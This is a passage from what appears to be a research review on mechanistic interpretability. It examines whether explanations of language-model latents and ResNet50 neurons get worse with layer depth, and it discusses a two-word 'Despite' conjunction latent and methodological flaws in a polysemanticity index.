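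| Gemma 2 2B latents, after revision | input score | 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 | 0.96, 0.94, 0.92, 0.91, 0.94 |
| Qwen3 1.7B latents, after revision | input score | 0, 7, 14, 21, 27 | 0.82, 0.66, 0.69, 0.70, 0.85 |

First-draft explanations get worse with depth, but revision removes most of the decline. The effect is clearest for near misses. Before revision, boundary rejection was 0.936 in layer 0 and 0.736 in layer 24. Revision raised these to 0.960 and 0.940, narrowing the gap from 20 points to 2. The first drafts for late layers were too broad, but the revised explanations described late latents almost as well as early ones.

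The revised scores are probably somewhat too high, because Liu and colleagues used the same scores to guide the revisions and to choose the best round, and the agent could rewrite its test texts as well as the description. Scoring the final descriptions on new texts would show how much of the gain is real. The Qwen3 results also come from only 20 latents per layer.

The lowest scores for Gemma's neurons and Qwen3's latents are in layers before or around the middle. Puri and colleagues inspected 50 neurons from layer 12 by hand and found many highly polysemantic ones, which suggests that unrelated alternatives, rather than conjunctions, caused the low scores there. They had tuned their method on layer 20, which may explain part of that layer's lead.

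#### A combination that DAFI explained

One latent in layer 18 shows that a real combination can be easy to explain once someone finds it. DAFI first tried each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in Gemma's vocabulary on its own, and none activated the latent. It then put "Despite" in front of every token, and 39 of these pairs activated the latent, including those with "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". The latent needs both "Despite" and a suitable word after it, so it is a conjunction with syntax. DAFI's final description scored 1.0 on both activation coverage and boundary rejection.

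Finding this combination was much harder than describing it. When the agent tried "Despite" with a random sample of 50,000 tokens, only four activated the latent. A method that tested single words would have missed it.

#### Deeper neurons with more meanings

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about depth. They found that neurons in the last main stage of ResNet50 scored significantly higher on their polysemanticity index than neurons in the stage before it. To compute the index, they clustered the 50 image patches that most strongly activated each neuron, then multiplied three scores for how well separated the clusters were, how closely they followed the categories of the images, and how clearly each cluster matched one phrase.

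This is consistent with the finding that learned directions become clearer with depth. A late neuron could be polysemantic because it responds to either dog faces or car wheels, even though each pattern is easy to recognise and would be clear as a separate direction. The index measures this kind of response to alternative patterns and provides no evidence about features that need several patterns together.

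The trend is uncertain. Two of the three scores are higher for clusters that match image categories or familiar phrases. Late layers represent more whole objects and their parts, so their index could rise because the clusters are easier to name, even if the neurons are no more mixed. One of these scores also changed a lot with the software used to compare images with phrases, and the rank correlation between two versions was only 0.21.

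The separation score has a different problem. To estimate the score expected by chance, Gupta and Kumar rotated all of a neuron's data points together. A rotation leaves every distance between the points unchanged, so any real clusters remain. The rotated data therefore can't show how well separated clusters would be in data with no structure.

#### Simple features in late layers

The strongest argument against using depth to measure a feature's complexity is that the 10,000 directions Fel and colleagues analysed ranged from plain colours to whiskers, even though all of them came from one late layer. ResNet50's residual connections add a block's input to its output, so a colour that an early block detects can pass through the rest of the network almost unchanged. Complex features develop gradually as later blocks add to them. A late layer therefore contains features that the network finished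 computing at many different depths.

Depth can also be a misleading guide to complexity in early layers. Koo and Eddy moved whole motifs from the second layer to the first just by changing the pooling, with the same letters in each motif and hardly any effect on accuracy. Semantic regexes have more components in later layers, but these include alternatives as well as required parts, so the increase alone doesn't show that later features require more parts.

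Comparing features within one layer would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could take latents that need one word and latents that need two, such as the one for "Despite", and confirm the number by removing each word in turn. They would also have to match the two groups on how often their latents are active and give the explainer the same number of examples for each. If the two-word latents still scored lower, the extra word would be a much more likely cause than depth.
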